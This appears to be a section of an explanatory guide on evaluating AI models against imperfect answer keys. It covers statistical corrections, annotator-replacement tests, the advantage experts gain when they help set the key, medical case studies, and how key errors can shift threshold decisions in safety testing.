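The second model in the example above has a true accuracy of 85%, but the independence correction put it at 95%. The imperfect key marks 86% of the model's 10,000 answers as correct. Experts check another 400 answers drawn at random and find 344 correct (86%), while the key marks 348 as correct (87%). With λ = 1, the estimate is 86% + (86% − 87%) = 85%.

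The method is unbiased because the checked answers are a random sample. On average, the imperfect key marks the same share of checked and unchecked answers correct, so the two terms with λ cancel and leave the accuracy the experts would have found if they had checked everything. This holds for any λ fixed in advance, whatever the cause of the key's errors. Shared errors don't bias the estimate, because they appear in the sample at their usual rate and the experts mark them as wrong.

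A good choice of λ makes the estimate more precise. In this example, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points from the 400 expert checks alone, 1.5 points with λ = 1, and 1.4 points with the best value, about 0.63. Reaching 1.4 points with expert checks alone would take roughly 250 more checks, and a more accurate key would save more than that.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) improves the method by dividing the items into groups and sampling from each. This can help when, for example, an automated judge is reliable on arithmetic but not on law.

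The sample has to be random, or the evaluator has to know each answer's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly. If experts see only the disputed answers, the errors no longer cancel out. Leaderboards that choose each comparison based on earlier results need special versions of the method, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

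The amount of expert work also depends on the format. On a multiple-choice test, experts can settle the right answers to 400 items once, and the evaluator can reuse them for every model. When a judge marks free-text answers, experts have to check a new sample for each model. In both cases, "true accuracy" means accuracy according to the experts, so the method can't correct the experts' own mistakes.

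### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Some evaluators want to know whether they can do without human annotators altogether. Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this decision:

1. Several people and the model label the same items.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and finds out, for each item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
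3. Let d be the share of items on which the person does at least as well as the model, minus the share on which the model does at least as well as the person.
4. The evaluator tests whether d is significantly smaller than a margin, ε. If it is, the model beats that person.
5. After repeating this for everyone, the evaluator may replace the annotators if the model beats at least half of them.

The margin is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The test statistic is

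t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Suppose that, on 100 items, the person does better on 20, the model does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Then d is 0.05. With ε = 0.15, t is about −1.7, which is just significant at the 5% level, and the model wins. With ε = 0.10, t is about −0.8 and it doesn't. The evaluator should therefore choose the margin before seeing any results.

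This test is a better basis for replacing people than a high agreement rate with the majority, because it accounts for how often individual people also disagree with the majority. But it measures agreement, so a model that shares the annotators' misconceptions will do well. The test can also be easier to pass when the annotators are careless and seldom agree with each other.

The test needs several people to label every item, but large projects often give different items to different people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is designed for judges without shared annotators, and checks whether agreement across all the human annotations would remain about as good if the model replaced a person.

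### Reporting the score under every defensible key

The simplest safeguard, which needs no statistical model, is to score the same answers against every key that a competent person could defend for the purpose, report all the results, and say whether the conclusion depends on the choice of key.

Whether the choice of key matters depends on the decision being made. Krause and colleagues found the same ranking of three retinopathy systems under both keys, so anyone choosing between the systems could ignore the dispute about keys. A developer deciding whether sharper images were worthwhile would have had to consider it. The AUC of Epic's updated sepsis model was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. A hospital that requires 0.80 can accept the model under any of those definitions, but one that requires 0.90 must first decide which definition to use.

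The evaluator should list the keys before scoring anything, to avoid the temptation to find reasons against a key that gives an unwelcome result. A key with known mistakes is not defensible just because it is official. Comparing two keys from the same panel, such as its vote and its later consensus, is a weaker test of a result's robustness than comparing keys from separate panels.

The range of scores is not a confidence interval, and true accuracy can lie outside it if all the keys contain the same error. If evaluators publish the model's answer to every item, readers who prefer another key can calculate the score themselves.

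## Judging claims that a model matches or beats experts

A claim that a model matches or beats experts depends on two scores, the model's and the experts'. If the experts helped write the answer key, their score is too high, and a model that is better than they are can look worse.

### The advantage of being on the panel

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no items independently, each is right 80% of the time, and their majority vote becomes the answer key. An expert disagrees with this key only when both colleagues give the other answer. The expert is right and both colleagues are wrong on 0.8 × 0.2² = 3.2% of items, and the expert is wrong and both colleagues are right on 0.2 × 0.8² = 12.8%. Each expert therefore agrees with the key 84% of the time.

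Scoring experts against their own panel's majority vote inflates their scores, because each expert's vote helps decide the majority. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right on 89.6% of items, and each expert agrees with it on 84%. An equally skilled outsider, whose vote doesn't count toward the majority, agrees with it on only 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with it on 81.7%, so an evaluator would report that the experts beat the model, even though the model makes half as many mistakes. The model would have to be right 92.9% of the time to match the experts' score.

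*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* remedies this by leaving out each expert in turn and scoring both that expert and the model against the rest. With a panel of three, the two remaining experts disagree on 32% of items, so the evaluator can give each answer credit for the share of them who agree with it.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with the remaining experts |
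|---|---|---|---|
| Panel member | 80% | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| Equally skilled outsider | 80% | 73.8% | 68.0% |
| Better model | 90% | 81.7% | 74.0% |

Evaluators have to score the model against the same reduced panels they use for the experts. If they scored the experts against their colleagues but the model against the full majority, a model no better than the experts would appear to score 73.8% to their 68.0%. The test's designers recommend at least three annotators, because with two, the result depends on the habits of the one who remains.

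The advantage shrinks as the panel grows. In this example it is 10.2 percentage points on a panel of three, 4.9 on a panel of five, and about half a point on a panel of 13. It is harder to remove after a discussion, because an expert who was persuasive has changed the others' answers. The evaluator then needs either the experts' answers from before the discussion or experts from outside the panel, like the general ophthalmologists in the study by Krause and colleagues.

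### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when the thing being tested helps to form the reference. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives an example. Researchers want to know whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery, and their reference is whether the patient had surgery. But the surgeons looked at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate, so it will seem to predict surgery better than it would if they had not seen it.

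*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of scans that check whether a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain, has stopped working. The reference was whether neurosurgeons decided to operate on the shunt after seeing the scans. Pavlou and colleagues accept this reference as reasonable because no independent standard existed, but it probably made the scans look more sensitive than they were.

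They distinguish this from diagnostic review bias, in which the person setting the reference has seen the test's result and may search harder for disease when it is positive. That bias can favour a model, and may have done so in the study of lung clots, where the readers who settled disputes could see the AI's output.

Correcting for incorporation bias requires knowing how much the test influenced the reference. If the reference is a simple vote, anyone with the individual answers can recount it without one expert, but a clinical judgement usually leaves no record of the test's influence. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of research in traditional Chinese medicine, concludes that "no meta-analytic adjustment can restore the missing independence" in studies where the appearance of the tongue was, or may have been, part of the definition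 of the syndrome it was supposed to detect.

### Three anaesthesiologists and a senior colleague

*Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (Onur, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with experts on ultrasound images of a nerve block, in which a doctor injects local anaesthetic between layers of chest muscle to reduce pain after heart surgery. Three anaesthesiologists independently judged from images of 115 patients whether the anaesthetic had spread as intended. A senior colleague then set the final answers after seeing the same images and the three experts' labels. Five AI systems, used through free consumer accounts in June 2026, classified the same images.

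The experts had a balanced accuracy of 76.9% to 91.9% against the final answers, and the AI systems had 44.6% to 66.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a system that gives every image the same label scores 50%. Grok 4.3 called 108 of the 115 blocks successful and matched 70.4% of the final answers, but its balanced accuracy was 48.2%.

The senior expert's answer matched the three experts' majority in every case, including the 45 in which one of them dissented. A judge who independently sided with the majority in nine disputes out of ten would have less than a 1% chance of doing so 45 times in a row. The experts' labels therefore very probably influenced the final answers, although the study's records don't show how. The answer key was in effect the three experts' majority vote, which gave them an advantage because their own votes helped set it.

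Onur and colleagues also scored the AI systems against each expert's own labels. The experts' balanced accuracies against each other follow from the published counts:

| Key | Experts | Kimi K2.6 | Other four AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior expert's final answers | 76.9%, 81.0% and 91.9% | 66.9% | 44.6–53.5% |
| Expert 1's labels | 68.1% and 71.9% | 60.8% | 47.8–53.9% |
| Expert 2's labels | 57.9% and 68.9% | 55.4% | 42.3–51.4% |
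| Expert 3's labels | 57.7% and 72.4% | 64.9% | 45.5–51.5% |

Under the final key, every expert leads Kimi K2.6 by at least ten points, but under Expert 3's labels, Expert 2 is seven points behind Kimi. Each expert judged only about 30 blocks unsuccessful, so Kimi's figures in the last three rows are uncertain by seven to nine points either way, and those rows are only weak evidence that Kimi is as good as any of the experts. The experts' lead under the final key is also only weak evidence that Kimi is worse than they are.

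The study does support the conclusion that the other four systems hardly followed the experts' judgement, because they scored close to 50% whichever expert supplied the answer key. It doesn't show how often the experts were right about where the anaesthetic went.

Five more patients had not had the injection, so the researchers knew the right answer without asking anyone. All four doctors saw no anaesthetic in any of these patients. The AI systems reported at least some in 17 of their 25 answers, and Grok called all five blocks successful. Five patients are very few, and their images were easy for an experienced doctor to recognise because they had no needle in them. Even so, these results are better evidence of a real difference in skill than the experts' lead on the other 115 patients.

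### Thirteen experts measuring the heart

Howard, Stowell and colleagues (2021) used a much larger panel in *Automated Left Ventricular Dimension Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence*. Their AI measures the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, on ultrasound images. Thirteen UK experts each measured 200 images twice without seeing anyone else's measurements, and the median became the reference for each image. The researchers compared the AI and the individual experts with this reference and reported the standard deviation of the differences, which they call precision (smaller is better). For the chamber's internal diameter, it was 3.5 mm for the AI and 4.4 mm for individual experts.

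The median included each expert's own measurements, which gave the experts a small advantage, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge. By a rough calculation assuming independent errors, equally good experts from outside the panel would have had a precision of about 4.7 mm. The AI's lead is therefore, if anything, slightly larger than it looks.

A different feature of the study favours the AI. Nine of the 13 experts had also labelled the AI's training images, so it may have learned their habits, such as where they place the edge of a blurred wall. Scoring it against only the other four experts would show whether this mattered.

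An AI that learns from many experts should be good at predicting their median, because their individual errors tend to cancel out in training. On most images taken when the heart was relaxed, the AI's measurement was near the middle of the experts' range. Its median error on those images was 1.1 mm, the same as for the expert closest to the consensus, compared with 2.8 mm for the expert furthest from the consensus.

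The study is good evidence that, on a chosen frame, the AI can predict the consensus of UK specialists better than a typical specialist can. Howard and colleagues describe its performance as "on par with human experts", which is a fair reading. The study is not evidence that the AI is closer to the true size of the heart. Both the AI and the experts had trouble telling the chamber's back wall from the nearby mitral valve, and if most of the experts made the same mistake on an image, their median would include it. The researchers also picked the frames in advance, whereas in practice doctors often move back and forth through the video to identify the structures.

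### Why agreement is not enough

A perfect score for agreement with experts means that a model reproduces their consensus. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proves that, under its own measure, the ideal model for questions with fixed categories predicts the annotators' majority vote. If three experts are each independently right 80% of the time and their majority vote is the answer key, the key is right on 89.6% of items. A model that copied the majority, including its errors, would therefore score 100%, while a model that was always right would score only 89.6%.

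Leaving out one expert at a time does not solve this problem. The copying model would agree with an individual expert 84% of the time, while the model that was always right would agree only 80% of the time. When a model disagrees with the experts, the score alone doesn't show whether it is correcting them or making an error.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, work out what else an evaluator has to assume to show that a model beats the average annotator. Their argument compares two limits:

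1. Two annotators always agree when both are right. If being right is independent or positively correlated between annotators, their average accuracy can't be much more than the square root of their average agreement with each other. (With a small panel, a cautious evaluator uses a somewhat higher limit.)
2. Suppose that, where the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong answer. Its true accuracy is then at least as high as its agreement with the majority.
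3. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

In the example with three experts, their average agreement is 68%, so their accuracy is at most about √0.68 = 82.5%. The model that is right 90% of the time agrees with the majority on 81.7% of items, just below that limit, so it fails the test. With five such experts, it agrees with the majority on 85.4% and passes. A model that is better than the experts can therefore fail when the panel is small, but one that isn't better won't pass if the assumptions hold and the sample is large.

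Xu and colleagues applied it to 10,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, five people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. By the cautious calculation, their average accuracy was at most 90.4%, while the best model matched the combined labels on 91.9% of pairs. Using a less cautious limit of 87.9%, the researchers were more than 99.9% confident that the model was better.

That confidence accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for a wrong assumption. The second step fails if the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators, which is likely when it was trained on labels from similar people. Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two simple tasks that asked people which colour or shape was most common in a picture, with a computer supplying the right answer. The assumptions held, but miscounting doesn't involve misconceptions that a model could learn.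 The researchers sensibly advise collecting a small set of true answers where possible.

### References that do not depend on opinion

To show that a model is better than experts, the evaluator needs a reference that could prove the experts wrong. In a game, the final result is such a reference, so nobody needed a panel to establish that the program AlphaGo had beaten leading Go players.

An experiment can do the same in science. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a study in which language models and human experts predicted the outcomes of neuroscience experiments. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average and the experts 63.4%. If the models had not seen the results in training, this is evidence that they predict better than the experts. The same paper cites a neurology exam on which language models scored 85.0% and people averaged 73.8%. Examiners wrote the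 exam's key, so that result shows only that the models agreed with the examiners more often than the average test-taker did.

Later outcomes can reveal what a diagnosis missed. Pavlou and colleagues suggest comparing a test directly with future clinical events when the reference is unreliable, but the follow-up has to be long enough. In a review they describe of MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis, follow-up lasted from seven months to 14 years, and the studies with shorter follow-up tended to overstate the scans' sensitivity and understate their specificity. Treatment can also hide the right answer, because a patient who was diagnosed early and cured may look like a false alarm.

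An outcome may also be too remote from the question. In the nerve-block study, patients whose blocks the senior expert had called successful had less pain one to two days later. This may not show that the labels were correct, because 16 of the 86 patients in this group had received the painkiller tramadol, compared with one of the other 29. The researchers also had images of only the left side, although every patient had an injection on each side.

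In mathematics and some areas of software, a formal proof avoids these difficulties. A program checks every logical step, so a valid proof holds even if every expert expected the opposite. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

Even a model that learned everything from experts can turn out to be better than they are. Xu and colleagues cite research from 1970 in which simple models trained to imitate experts' predictions were more accurate than the experts. The researchers could discover this only because they scored both the models and the experts against something other than the experts' own predictions.

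### When a decision depends on a threshold

A faulty answer key often leaves the ranking of models unchanged. But if a decision depends on whether one model's score is above a fixed number, the evaluator has to consider whether the key's errors raise or lower that score.

If a test for dangerous abilities has wrong answers in its key, right answers can be marked wrong and the score can understate the danger. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can solve half of a set of problems about making a hazardous substance. The model can solve 60% of them, but a fifth of the keyed answers are wrong and the model never matches those. It scores 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%, so the developer adds no safeguards. The best solution is to repair the key. Until then, the developer could lower the threshold to 0.50 × 0.80 = 40%, or further if the key's error rate might be higher than a fifth.

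The panel-member advantage has the same effect if the threshold is expert performance. The model that was right 90% of the time scored below experts who were right 80% of the time, so a developer who had promised safeguards for any model that performs at expert level would wrongly conclude that this model didn't need them yet.

In a test of safe behaviour, the dangerous fault is an answer key or grader that accepts bad answers. Suppose a model must respond safely in 99% of conversations but responds unsafely in 2%. If the grader accepts half of the unsafe responses, the model scores 99% and passes, even though it responds unsafely twice as often as permitted.

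The direction of the error also determines which answers to re-check. In tests of dangerous abilities, a reviewer should start with the answers marked wrong. In tests of safe behaviour, the reviewer should start with the responses marked safe and check a large sample. In this example, about one in a hundred responses marked safe is unsafe, so a sample of 50 would probably contain no unsafe ones.

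The opposite errors matter too, because they can lead a developer to restrict a harmless model or to train a safe one to refuse reasonable requests. Before they see the score, evaluators should decide which mistake would be worse.

### A reader's checklist

Any study that follows STARD-AI, a guideline for reporting studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI, should include some of what a reader needs to know. The guideline appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist* paraphrases all 40 items for a study of software that detects AI-written text. According to this checklist, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it, and say whether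 they fixed its categories and cut-offs in advance. They should also say whether the people who set the reference could see the test's results, and whether the people reading the test could see the reference. These requirements date from the 2015 version, which covers diagnostic tests in general. Under the 2025 version, researchers should also report who labelled the data, with what expertise and by what procedure, and whether the AI's outputs are available for others to check.

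A study can follow the guideline without having an independent key. Onur and colleagues used the guideline to write up the nerve-block study, and they state that the senior expert saw the other experts' labels. The guideline's questions about blinding concern the test, which in most studies is the AI. A study can therefore report that the experts who wrote the key didn't see the AI's answers, even when those same experts are the ones it compares with the AI.

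A reader of a claim about expert performance can ask:

- Did any of the experts in the comparison help to set the reference? If so, look for scores against panels that exclude them.
- Did anyone setting the reference see the model's answers, or start from a draft that a model had written?
- Did the model train on labels from the same experts or the same hospital?
- Which experts did it beat? If three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam, a model that scores 70 beats their average but only one of them.
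- Did the experts have the information and tools they would normally use? A doctor limited to one still image is doing a different job.
- What happened to the unclear cases?
- How long after the test did the researchers establish the reference, and did anyone treat the patient in between?
- Does the claim go beyond agreement? "Matches experts" can rest on an expert key, but "beats experts" needs an outcome, an experiment, a proof or some other reference that could show the experts to be wrong.
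- If a decision depends on a threshold, would the model still fall on the same side of it after allowing for the key's errors in the more dangerous direction?
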